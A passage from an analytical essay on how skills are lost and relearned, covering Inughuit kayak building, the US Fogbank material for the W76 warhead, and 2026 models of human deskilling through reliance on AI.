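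In 1859 he set out to find them with 50 or 60 people, carrying their kayaks on sledges about six metres long. At least 24 of the party turned back on the way. The rest, perhaps 30 people, reached Greenland in about 1862 or 1863. Several of them died when a fire they had lit set off explosives that Hayes had left in a cabin. Even so, there may have been about one migrant for every five or six Inughuit. The two groups could understand each other's dialects, and some intermarried. Qillarsuaq stayed for about seven years, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, and some of his followers never left. So the Inughuit had teachers living among them and time to watch a kayak being built more than once.

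The Inughuit took up the tools immediately, and their population began to grow. Boyd and colleagues treat this growth as a sign of how useful the tools were, but it is a rough sign at best, because the migrants also added to the population. More than a third of the Inughuit today descend directly from those migrants.

The shape of the new kayaks is better evidence that the knowledge came from Baffin Island. Around 1900, Inughuit kayaks closely resembled the large, broad kayaks used there and looked much less like the small, sleek ones of West Greenland. People rebuilding the kayak from memory would have had no reason to arrive at the Baffin design. Over the next half century, the Inughuit kayak came to resemble the West Greenland type.

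The Inughuit may have taken longer to become skilled at using the kayak. In *Ethnology of the Greenland Eskimos*, written after the Second World War, the Danish archaeologist Therkel Mathiassen still called their kayak clumsy and considered its users much less skilled than other Greenlanders. The Inughuit also had less chance to practise than hunters in southern Greenland, who could use their kayaks all year.

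### When the Inughuit stopped building kayaks

Mathiassen explains the loss differently. Excavations show that people in the district once had kayaks, bows and fish spears, but he thought they had then gone without them for several hundred years, probably because wood was scarce. On this view, the Inughuit stopped building kayaks because they lacked the wood, and later lost the knowledge because they no longer used it.

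The earliest written evidence also counts against the claim that an epidemic in the 1820s destroyed these skills. According to Harper's *John Sakeouse and the Polar Inuit*, Europeans first met the Inughuit in August 1818, when a British ship came upon men travelling by dog sledge near Cape York. The expedition's commander reported that the Inughuit knew nothing of canoes, which he attributed to the lack of wood and the short season of open water. They had no names for kinds of fish and didn't seem to eat them. They also described an animal, probably the caribou, that was too big for them to kill. So all three skills seem to have been missing some years before the epidemic.

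The British saw only about eighteen people, never visited a house, and relied on an interpreter who at first could barely follow the dialect. Inughuit living further north may still have had kayaks. But the simplest explanation is that the epidemic story has the wrong date, the wrong cause, or both.

Scarcity of wood doesn't fully explain why the Inughuit lacked kayaks and fish spears, although wood was so precious that when the British gave their visitors a teak plank, the men split it into small pieces to share. The Inughuit made other spears from narwhal tusk, so they could presumably have used it for the shaft of a fish spear too. Kayaks also came back in the 1860s, more than forty years before a trading post opened in the district, although visiting ships may have left some timber by then. Much earlier, about 4,500 years ago, people crossed open water in the region to reach the remote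 Kitsissut islands in kayak-like boats, according to Live Science's *Paleo-Inuit people braved icy seas to reach remote Greenland islands*, though driftwood may have been easier to find then.

A kayak found in 1921 at Morris Bay, in Washington Land, is the best evidence against a gap of several centuries. CARD (2020), a database of radiocarbon dates, lists an age of 190 ± 30 years for a piece of caribou antler from the kayak's harpoon rest and, in a second entry, 180 ± 30 years for a scraper found with it. Radiocarbon ages count back from 1950, so these point loosely to the middle of the eighteenth century. But the amount of radiocarbon in the air has varied, so ages this recent can match several periods from the seventeenth century onwards. The ages also date the death of the caribou, which could have been some time before anyone built the kayak.

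The archaeologists who obtained the dates argue in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) that the kayak belongs to a local tradition that lasted until shortly before the colonial period. They rely partly on comparisons with other finds from the region, because the kayak lay alone in a cache on a stony slope, with no settlement nearby. The Inughuit were the closest Inuit group, but nothing at the site identifies the owner. A longer study, *The Morris Bay Kayak* (Walls, Knudsen and Larsen, 2016), still describes the role of kayak hunting in Inughuit history as poorly understood, and places the apparent loss of the practice sometime before the nineteenth century.

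Most likely, people in the region were still building kayaks in the eighteenth century and the Inughuit had stopped by 1818. If so, the skill was lost too late to fit Mathiassen's gap of several hundred years and too early for an epidemic in the 1820s to be the cause. An earlier epidemic, a shortage of wood, or both could have caused the loss. If wood was so scarce that a family rarely built a kayak, few people would have learned how, and even a small outbreak could have killed them all. Harper says the reasons are not known.

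The Inughuit regained the skill from people who already had it, but what the case shows depends on whether they had enough wood before then. If they did, capable people who needed a kayak failed to reinvent it for at least forty years, and probably longer. If they had no wood, they might have failed to build one even with perfect instructions.

### How a few holders can die together

Even if the epidemic story is wrong about Greenland, it describes a real danger for any skill that only a few people have. If they all die at once, the skill disappears without a gradual decline. The last kayak they build may be as good as any before it, and the next generation may be just as able to learn, but nobody is left to teach them.

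Suppose that five people know how to build a kayak, and that each has a 40% chance of dying before teaching anyone else. If the deaths are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose that all five are old and a disease arrives that kills 90% of old people. The chance of losing all five rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Younger holders make a large difference. The table assumes that the same disease kills only 10% of the young.

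| Who knows the skill | Chance that the disease kills them all |
|---|---|
| Five old people | 59% |
| Four old people and one young one | 6.6% |
| Three old people and two young ones | 0.7% |

Adding more old people lowers the risk much less than adding young ones. It would take 44 old people to bring the risk below 1%, while three old people and two young ones are enough. Nobody knows how many Inughuit could build a kayak or how old they were, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of what happened.

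An average risk can also hide a shared danger. In another example, the disease has a one in three chance of arriving during the years when the five old builders could still teach someone. If it comes, each has a 90% chance of dying, and if it doesn't, each has a 15% chance. Each builder's overall risk is still 40%, as in the first example, but the chance of losing all five is about 20% instead of 1%, because the disease raises the risk for all of them at once.

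### Age groups and outsiders

Even without an epidemic, never-skilling could leave a profession's knowledge in one age group, because the remaining practitioners would all have trained before AI arrived. Retirement is easier to foresee than an epidemic, and retired people can still teach for a while. But a deliberate reserve of practitioners would need people of different ages, and the table suggests that even one or two young practitioners would help more than many extra veterans.

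Recovery also depended on outsiders who had kept the skill. The Inughuit relearned kayak building from people from Baffin Island, who had gone north because of a murder, a feud and a chance meeting with a British ship. Isolation had left the Inughuit without teachers, but it had also kept whatever ended kayak building among them from ending it on Baffin Island. Similarly, doctors who can no longer do a procedure without AI could learn it at a hospital where doctors still do. If every hospital adopts the same AI system at about the same time, there may be no hospital left where they can learn it.

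## Fogbank, a material the United States had to relearn how to make

The Inughuit, who lost the skill of building kayaks, had no written instructions for it. The United States had archives and engineers, but it still lost the skill of making Fogbank in about ten years. Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that the US Navy carries on its submarines. A government plant made Fogbank in the 1980s. Production stopped because the warheads were finished, and the people who had done the work retired or moved on. By 2000, when the warheads needed refurbishing, almost nobody who knew how to make Fogbank still worked for the nuclear weapons agency, even though there had been no epidemic and no shortage of capable people.

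### How production stopped and restarted

During the Cold War, the United States replaced old warheads with new designs, so it had little reason to keep the means of making the old ones. In 1992 it stopped underground nuclear tests and the development of untested designs. From 1996 the government aimed to keep its existing warheads in service for another 20 to 30 years by renewing parts as they aged, which meant the W76 would need new Fogbank.

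The most detailed public account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Fogbank plant at Y-12, a weapons site in Tennessee, had closed in the 1990s, and the government had dismantled all but a small pilot plant for making test quantities. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US warheads, had few records of how Fogbank was made.

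In 2000, NNSA ranked Fogbank among the highest risks to the W76 programme and decided to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and NNSA would consider a substitute that was easier to make.

The work did not go as planned. The new plant was the first manufacturing facility built at Y-12 in 30 years, so staff there were out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff, and disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. Work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons, and only partly resumed the following year.

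NNSA dropped the substitute almost immediately because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme lists that assumption among those that often prove wrong. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had worked in past nuclear tests. People who lose one technique can often switch to another, but without nuclear tests, NNSA would have needed computer models to show that a substitute worked, and in 2000 the models weren't good enough.

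In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and the factories, but still missed its September deadline for the first refurbished warhead. The Navy may have waited longer than GAO expected. In June 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, cited the Los Angeles Times in reporting that NNSA had apparently not yet delivered any refurbished warheads (*NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public*, 2009).

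| Milestone | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New plant starts work | March 2005 | About a year late |
| First refurbished warhead | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts replacing old warheads | April 2008 | Postponed to April 2009, with apparently no deliveries by early June |

The relearning took roughly as long as NNSA had expected. NNSA had allowed two years, and about two and a half passed between the plant's opening and the first refurbished warhead. GAO points out that the warhead was late by almost exactly as much as the plant was. Losing the skill made the programme vulnerable, but much of the delay came from starting late.

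The problems added $69 million to the cost of the programme. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on a substitute, which it took up again in 2007, and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas factory that assembles warheads, on standby for a year. The idle year therefore cost slightly more than fixing production, and part of that money kept the Pantex technicians in practice while they had no warheads to assemble. Some accounts put the total at $92 million because they count the $23 million twice. The full cost of relearning was higher than $69 million, which excludes what NNSA had always planned to spend, including the cost of the new plant.

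### What the records left out

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the W76, explained the production failures in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, to which Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* later drew attention. The quality of the material depended on a feature of the old process that nobody had recognized as important and that the original makers had never documented, tested or controlled. The new process didn't reproduce this feature, and the results were poor. Once investigators had traced the fault, the new team could control the feature deliberately.

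NNSA could have avoided some of the trouble by keeping more documents and interviewing staff before they left. But even a complete archive would have lacked the most important detail, because the original makers didn't know there was anything to explain. For the same reason, the retired workers might not have been able to supply it, which makes this a more serious problem than ordinary tacit knowledge.

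The original workers could still make good Fogbank because they repeated the whole process, including the parts they didn't understand. Apprentices in any craft do this when they copy a teacher's habits without knowing which ones matter. A plant that had stayed open might have run into trouble too, for example if a supplier had changed something, but its staff would have known when the product was last good and could have looked for what had changed since. After a break of more than 15 years, in a new building with new equipment and new people, almost everything had changed at once.

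More thorough records might narrow the gap. A modern plant could log thousands of measurements with no immediate use, and someone could search them when a batch failed, but somebody would still have to decide what to measure. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked line by line avoids this problem because every step has to be explicit, but few skills can be written out that way.

### Whether people can uninvent a weapon

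In 1995, five years before NNSA drew up its plan for Fogbank, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued that a country could lose much of its ability to make nuclear weapons just by no longer making them. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), answered the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They agreed that the physics in textbooks will last, barring a social catastrophe. But they argued that designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which could disappear if all design and production stopped for about two generations. A later government could still obtain nuclear weapons, but it would have to reinvent them, and MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason to expect the tacit skills to be easier to create the second time.

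MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the US weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said they still needed judgment to know when to trust the results. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, who also reviewed their work. It took newcomers about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Factory workers needed judgment too. According to one account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", workers learn to bridge the gaps in the specifications, and "improved" parts often fail in new ways.

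One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good weapon designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another estimated about seventy. By Henrich's formula, fifty people can sustain a difficulty (α/β) of only about 4.5, well below the values of 6 to 9 used earlier to illustrate hard skills. Perhaps long apprenticeships and full-time practice made weapon design much easier to pass on than its complexity suggests. The designers may also have learned a lot from the thousands of other scientists and engineers around them, which would make their effective population much larger than fifty.

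The interviewees had reasons to stress their own importance. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, and that some may have been an elite defending its occupation. So they also looked at countries that had tried to copy the first American bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), their newspaper summary of the argument, points out that the Soviet Union needed four years, slightly longer than the original project, despite having a detailed description of the bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Britain took five years, even though more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos and some of them helped write a manual from memory.

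These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which would have taken years however much their designers knew. If the main obstacle had been a lack of personal contact with the original designers, Britain should have finished faster than the Soviet Union, which had nobody from the American project. The reason it didn't may be that it had fewer resources and trouble getting skilled staff released from other work. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that every later nuclear state seems to have succeeded in its first test, which counts against a strong version of their view.

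Fogbank is in some ways a clearer test of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because the same country was making the same material at the same site, and it fits the argument fairly well. MacKenzie came close to describing the problem in advance. In *Wasting Assets*, published in the London Review of Books in January 1997, he doubted that a government project to preserve designers' knowledge would fully succeed, partly because production processes change over time in ways that are hard to document. But Fogbank was one material, so it can't show whether a whole weapons programme would be as hard to rebuild. The break in full production also lasted less than 20 years, well short of the two generations MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

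### What money could and couldn't buy

Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours disarmament, takes almost the opposite lesson from Fogbank. It argues that the government only had to give the problem some emphasis to recover the skill. It also notes that people had cited the loss as a reason to build new warheads, so they had an interest in making it look serious. Nuclear Watch has an interest too, since it wants to show that the country can maintain its existing warheads until it gives them up.

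Weapon design offers some support for the view that a state can rebuild the skills it pays for. After nuclear tests ended, new experimental facilities and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation of weapons scientists, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of teaching weapons work and a research centre that preserves the laboratory's knowledge. In these cases, though, the laboratories could train newcomers while experienced people were still there, which is easier than reviving a lost skill.

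There also seem to be few technologies that people lost and never recovered or matched. *Technically Lost*, an essay by criticalmaas, cites the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois's argument that the confirmed cases are marginal, then considers technologies that fell out of use for so long that nobody can readily make them again. Fogbank was in that position in 2000. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, since a country would also have to dismantle the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

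So a determined state can probably recover most skills, but not always in time. Code Blue had money and top priority six months before the deadline, and still missed it. The Navy could wait because its old warheads remained in service, although it had to replace some of their ageing parts. A hospital whose AI system fails may need someone who can read a scan that same day.

NNSA had experienced staff as well as money. The design laboratories had never closed, and Y-12 still employed people who made other weapon parts. These staff no longer knew how to make Fogbank, but they had many related skills, including the ability to recognize a bad batch and investigate the cause. Without those skills, NNSA could have followed the surviving instructions, produced faulty material and perhaps never noticed.

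Switching to the substitute would have required much the same people, because Los Alamos had to show by computer modelling that it would work. NNSA might instead have salvaged old material, as it did for the B61 bomb after failing to make a substitute for a material it no longer produced. It took the original material from bombs it was scrapping, and still met its deadline only because the government had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. Salvage is also possible only while there are scrapped weapons to take material from. With no related experts and nothing to salvage, the country might have had to retire the W76 or repeat much of the original research.

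The same may be true of professions that use AI. If radiologists stopped reading one kind of scan without AI but kept reading others that way, they could probably relearn the lost skill from old cases and their knowledge of similar scans. But if AI took over every kind of scan at about the same time, the radiologists best able to lead that relearning would be losing their own skills too.

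## Models of lasting skill loss through reliance on AI

Work on Fogbank stopped because the warheads were finished. With AI, the work continues, but people have less reason to do it themselves. In three mathematical models from 2026, good AI leads people to practise or study less, and the resulting loss of skill or knowledge gives them even less reason to start again. Under some conditions, almost no human skill or knowledge remains. Some of these results follow from this feedback loop itself, but others depend on assumptions about how people learn.

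### Accurate advice and shared knowledge

Someone who works through a hard problem usually learns both the answer and something more general that others can use. A doctor with a difficult case, for example, finds out what is wrong with the patient and also learns something about the disease that can help other doctors. The doctor does all the work but benefits mainly from the diagnosis. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens when AI supplies the answer to the specific case.

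In this model, people make two guesses in every period, one about the world in general and one about their own case. A guess succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth. Knowledge is the precision of a guess, which is one divided by the variance of its error. If errors follow a bell curve, a guess with precision 1 succeeds 68% of the time and a guess with precision 4 succeeds 95% of the time. In the simplest version, a decision is good only if both guesses succeed. The chance of a good decision is then P(G) × P(C), where G is general knowledge, C is knowledge of the case, and P(x) is the chance that a guess with precision x succeeds.

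Two equations describe how people come to know things:

**C = C₀ + e + A**

**1/G(next period) = 1/(G + ne) + v**

Knowledge of the case is what a person knows at the start (C₀), plus effort (e), plus the precision of the AI's advice (A). General knowledge (G) grows with the combined effort of the n people who share what they learn, and goes out of date at a rate v because the world changes. People choose the effort that maximises their own chance of a good decision minus a penalty for effort. They ignore their own contribution to general knowledge because it is too small to matter to them.

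Better advice therefore reduces effort, since a person who already has a good answer gains little by improving it. Less general knowledge also reduces effort, because being right about the particular case helps a person less when they know less in general. The table shows where the equations settle if C₀ = 1, v = 0.1, n = 1 (in suitable units) and effort e reduces a person's payoff by e²/2.

| Precision of AI advice | Effort | Right about the world | Right about the case | Right about both |
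|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 72% | 72% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 66% | 79% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.061 | 61% | 85% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.012 | 44% | 95% | 42% |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 15% | 99.8% | 15% |

As AI advice improves, decisions get better at first and then much worse. Early on, AI fills a gap in what people know about their own cases. Once its advice is good, further improvement adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because there is less of it left. The pattern is the same when people's effort is counted against the benefit of better decisions. These numbers are only an illustration, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak under fairly mild conditions. That peak can be at zero AI advice, in which case any advice does harm in the long run.

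### When knowledge collapses suddenly

The decline in the table is gradual. A sudden collapse happens only if effort responds very strongly to its reward. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The table uses an elasticity of 1, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical value for a sudden collapse is 4.

The number 4 comes from comparing two rates of decline when general knowledge (G) is already scarce. If G halves, the effort needed to keep it from falling further drops to a quarter, because that effort is proportional to G². The reward for effort drops by only 29%, because P(G) is roughly proportional to the square root of G. With an elasticity of 4, a 29% drop in the reward also reduces effort to a quarter (0.71⁴ ≈ 0.25), so people make just enough effort to maintain G. With a higher elasticity, they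 make too little, and G keeps falling until none is left.

In that case a community can settle either at a high level of knowledge or at none, with a tipping point between them. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Above a certain accuracy, the high level disappears and knowledge falls to zero whatever its starting level.

An elasticity of 4 means that people would cut their effort by about a third if its reward fell by a tenth. That seems a large cut for doctors, who must complete years of training whatever AI can do, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such requirements make effort less elastic. Nobody has measured the elasticity, and Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, regard this as the most important gap in the model. Only sudden collapse requires elastic effort, although Kallel and El Louadi say this of collapse in general. The table shows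 knowledge gradually being lost at an elasticity of 1, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare falls to zero there too if AI's precision grows without limit.

### The remedy

Acemoglu and colleagues propose making AI's advice deliberately less precise. If knowledge has fallen below the tipping point, a regulator would first withhold the advice completely until people had rebuilt the stock of knowledge, then allow it back with a permanent cap on its accuracy. This works only if the stock is still large enough to recover without AI. In a short summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), MIT's Stone Center warns of the gradual disappearance of useful general knowledge and calls the two-phase policy necessary. In the paper itself, a community with enough knowledge can skip the first phase.

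The cap would be hard to set. In a very large community where sudden collapse is possible, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. No one knows where that collapse point is, and a regulator who overestimated it by a quarter could cause the collapse the cap was meant to prevent. Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its own product worse, so a cap might need international agreement.

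Pooling what people learn is safer, since sharing among more people always raises welfare in the model. But the AI accuracy that large groups can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of their size. With an elasticity of 5, a group ten times as large can tolerate advice that is about 0.9 units more precise.

### Other sources of knowledge

In the basic model, all new general knowledge comes from people, and all of them respond to AI in the same way. Small changes to either assumption greatly change the model's results.

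Kallel and El Louadi point out that AI already produces general knowledge, such as the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. Acemoglu and colleagues call this synthetic data and show that it prevents knowledge from reaching zero. How much it helps depends on the amount. If, in the last row of the table, AI also added general knowledge at two-thirds of the rate at which people added it before AI, the share of good decisions would be 67% instead of 15%, higher than anything in the table. People would still make almost no effort. They could use the shared knowledge but would have little practice in working anything out, so the supply of practitioners would still suffer.

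Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want, and argues that including them would change the results on stability. The equations support at least part of this. If one person in ten kept learning at the old rate regardless of what AI could do, general knowledge could never settle at zero, and the last row would rise from 15% to about 46%. These people might be older practitioners who still teach, or people who enjoy the subject.

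People may also put the effort they save into something else. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as partial support for the model, but note that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats or company wikis. AI might also help people turn private solutions into something others can use, for example by helping a clinician write up a difficult case.

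How AI pools knowledge also matters. In the companion model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, local AI systems trained on nearby or specialised sources reliably improve what people learn from one another. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. This resembles the experiments in which partly connected groups kept more variety than fully connected ones.

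### The enrichment paradox

General knowledge in these models is a shared stock of information, not the ability to do a job unaided. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models that ability directly. The title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In the paper, better AI corresponds to the richer food supply.

The model tracks human skill, H, and the share of work people delegate, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the AI's capability on the same scale. With new letters for the constants, to avoid confusion with Henrich's α and β, the equations are:

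**rate of change of H = r(H + s)(1 − H)(1 − D) − fHD**

**rate of change of D = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + cD̄]**

The first equation is learning minus forgetting. People learn at a rate r from the work they still do, and forget at a rate f in proportion to what they delegate. The small number s, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate (D̄ is the average amount delegated). The constants g and c set how strongly people respond to each.

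Park and colleagues ran the model with 100 simulated people. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They place the critical threshold at about K = 0.85, and estimate from AI and human scores on exams and coding tests that GPT-4 had already reached K = 0.86 in March 2023.

The 0.85 threshold depends heavily on where people start. The simulated people began with an average skill of 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 was already better than most of them. When Park and colleagues started the equations at a skill of 0.95 with almost no delegation, skill stayed near 1 for every K below 1. A profession of experts could therefore keep its skills while using an AI that would make a class of beginners dependent, until the AI matched the best human work. At K = 1, the independent state is no longer stable and the equations lead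 to dependence.

Fitting the model to data does little to test the threshold. Park and colleagues calculated a forgetting rate for each of four kinds of skill, including colonoscopy and flying, from a single measured or estimated decline. The model was certain to fit because a forgetting rate can always be chosen to match one decline.

They also fitted the first equation to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the international school tests, between 2003 and 2022. They used internet adoption in place of delegation to AI, since almost all of this period came before ChatGPT. Because they took adoption as an input instead of modelling it, they didn't need the second equation, which produces the collapse.

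The fit is close (R² = 0.946), and Park and colleagues prefer their equation to two simpler curves because it has only 3 parameters instead of 16 or 30. But the count of 3 leaves out the starting score that the equation needs for each country. Including those 15 scores would add about 69 points on their measure for comparing models, which penalises extra parameters, and would move their equation from the best of the three to the worst. They say that the evidence supports their forgetting rates, but that the threshold remains a hypothesis.

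### Derived and assumed irreversibility

Park and colleagues also conclude that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. The slow recovery comes from the term (H + s) in the first equation, which makes learning proportional to the skill people still have. If s is zero, a population that has lost all its skill can never relearn it by practising. This result follows from the assumption that people need the skill in order to acquire it, not from any feedback with AI.

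Even with that assumption, the claim that recovery takes centuries is doubtful. Park and colleagues say that with r = 0.05 and s = 0.01, people who have lost all their skill need about 2,000 time units to regain half of it. Solving the equation gives 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Skill takes about as long to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 when people delegate everything, at the forgetting rate used in the simulations. The table shows the recovery time for different values of s after people stop using AI.

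| How learning depends on remaining skill | Time to regain half the skill |
|---|---|
| Fully (s = 0) | Never |
| Almost fully (s = 0.01) | 92 |
| Partly (s = 0.25) | 29 |
| Not at all | 14 |

Learning might not depend on a group's remaining skill if outsiders can teach it. The Inughuit, for example, relearned kayak building from outside teachers. The equation excludes such teachers because H stands for the whole population and s is close to zero. Related skills and old records, like those NNSA had for Fogbank, would also raise s. The assumption that learning depends on remaining skill is most realistic when everyone delegates a skill and all the skills closest to it at the same time.

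Even without this assumption, people with little skill in the model keep delegating while AI is available, because it is better than they are. Full delegation with no skill is still a stable outcome if the term (H + s) is removed from the equation. So the feedback can keep people dependent while they have AI, but it can't explain why they would fail to relearn after they stop using it.

### Two learners and a boundary

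Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study the same feedback for a single learner, and locate the boundary between recovery and dependence more carefully. Their learner adjusts delegation by comparing results: if the AI's work gets better marks than the learner's own, the learner delegates more. In the notation used above, with A for the AI's skill, the equations are:

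**rate of change of H = H(1 − H)[(1 − D)(1 − H) − wDH]**

**rate of change of D = mD(1 − D)[(1 − H)² − (1 − A)²]**

The squared terms are errors, so the second equation compares the learner's error with the AI's. The constant w is the strength of forgetting, and m is how quickly the learner changes habits. If delegation is fixed, there is no trap, because the learner's final skill doesn't depend on their starting skill. For example, someone who always delegates 30% of the work ends up with a skill of 0.54 when w = 2. If delegation responds to results, the learner ends up either fully skilled and independent or fully dependent with no skill.

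Two hypothetical learners both start with a skill of 0.4 and use an AI with a skill of 0.5. One delegates 20% of the work at first and the other 30%. Under the equations with w = 2 and m = 3, they move in opposite directions. The last column shows someone who never uses AI.

| Time | Starts at 20%: skill | Delegation | Starts at 30%: skill | Delegation | No AI: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.40 |
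| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.43 | 41% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 22% | 0.39 | 55% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.11 | 100% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.95 |

Both learners delegate more at first because the AI is better than they are. The one who started at 20% practises enough to overtake the AI at about time 2, and then has less and less reason to delegate. The other improves a little, but delegation grows faster than skill, and forgetting outweighs practice before this learner catches up with the AI. For someone with a skill of 0.4, the boundary between these outcomes is at about 24% delegation. It rises with skill, so beginners can safely delegate the least, and it falls as AI improves.

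The learner who delegates 30% gets better results than the one without AI for about the first quarter of a time unit. Huang and Vishnoi prove that learners who start out worse than the AI always face such a reversal eventually, at the latest when an unaided learner would have matched the AI's skill. For a learner who starts at 0.4, that limit is 0.7 time units with an AI at 0.5, but 11 with an AI at 0.9 and 103 with an AI at 0.99. A learner with a very good AI could therefore get better results than an unaided one for a whole career.

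The reversal depends on the assumption that people who practise eventually do better than the AI. Unaided learners approach 1, the top of the scale, while the AI stays below it. In work where AI is already better than anyone, delegation might never lower the quality of the results. The loss of skill would then matter only if the AI failed or someone had to check it.

This model also multiplies learning by H, which Huang and Vishnoi describe as a convenient way to keep skill between 0 and 1, not as a finding about how people learn. Both outcomes still occur without this factor, because they come from the feedback between results and delegation. A learner who stops using AI recovers fairly quickly. From a skill of 0.04, the dependent learner in the table would need about four time units of unaided practice to get back to 0.5.

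### When AI teaches

Huang and Vishnoi also allow people to learn from the work they delegate, by studying the AI's answers. People who delegate everything then end up with a skill of qA/(q + w), where q is how strongly the answers teach. Huang and Vishnoi emphasise that a dependent state still exists but need not be a bad one. The same AI can improve beginners and deskill experts. For example, if A is 0.9 and study teaches three times as strongly as disuse erodes, someone who delegates everything rises to 0.68 from a starting skill of 0.4, but falls to 0.68 from a starting skill of 0.9.

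Skill can also rise in work that AI doesn't do. Park and colleagues modeled people dividing a fixed amount of time between two skills. When AI took over one skill and people spent all the time they saved on the other, their average skill ended up slightly higher than without AI. Once AI was good at both, both skills collapsed. The collapse follows from including only two skills in the model, which leaves people no other skill to practice. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the more important skills may be ones that don't exist yet, as has happened with earlier technologies. No one can model those skills in advance, so the models probably understate what people could gain, but new skills wouldn't necessarily help anyone recover an old one.

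### From practice to numbers

All three models concern effort and practice, while Henrich's concerns group size and copying. Learners in his model never stop practising. In the two delegation models, people learn only from their own work, so a profession of fifty people behaves on average like one of fifty thousand. Of the three, only Acemoglu and colleagues' model gives group size a role, and there it affects how much people share, not whom they learn from.

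The two kinds of model can describe successive stages of the same loss. Suppose 10,000 trainees start with a skill of 0.4, and their delegation is spread evenly between none and all of the work. If the boundary is at 24%, the roughly 7,600 who delegate more than that end up dependent, and the other 2,400 become practitioners. In Henrich's model, that reduction lowers the hardest skill the profession can sustain by 1.4 on his scale of difficulty. The most difficult skills could therefore decline in the next generation even if each of the 2,400 were as good as any trainee before them, which neither model predicts by itself.

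Henrich's model also suggests a route to recovery that the delegation models omit. Learners who rely on AI could copy the remaining practitioners, so their recovery would depend much less on how much skill they still have themselves.

### Testing the models

It would count against Acemoglu and colleagues' account if people kept adding to public knowledge in fields where AI gives accurate advice and nothing obliges them to keep learning. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI at different times, and tracking both how much people contribute and how many stop contributing. They consider the most distinctive prediction to be that AI's advice will eventually get worse as shared knowledge declines. The basic equations don't predict this, because they treat the precision of AI's advice as fixed and have people become less able to use it. Steady improvement in AI would therefore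 not refute the model.

Park and colleagues' threshold implies that skill should drop abruptly as AI improves, and that people who have lost most of their skill should regain it far more slowly than they lost it. A gradual decline or a quick recovery would be evidence against the threshold. An abrupt drop would be weaker evidence for it than it seems, since a new rule or a cheaper product could also make many people start delegating to AI at the same time.

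Huang and Vishnoi make the most specific prediction, that similar learners who start on opposite sides of the boundary will diverge. To test it, researchers would need to follow the same people for a long time, record what they delegate, and regularly give them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. Ordinary work records wouldn't be enough, because people choose which tasks to do themselves and may choose the ones they can still do.

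## Colonoscopy and breast screening with AI

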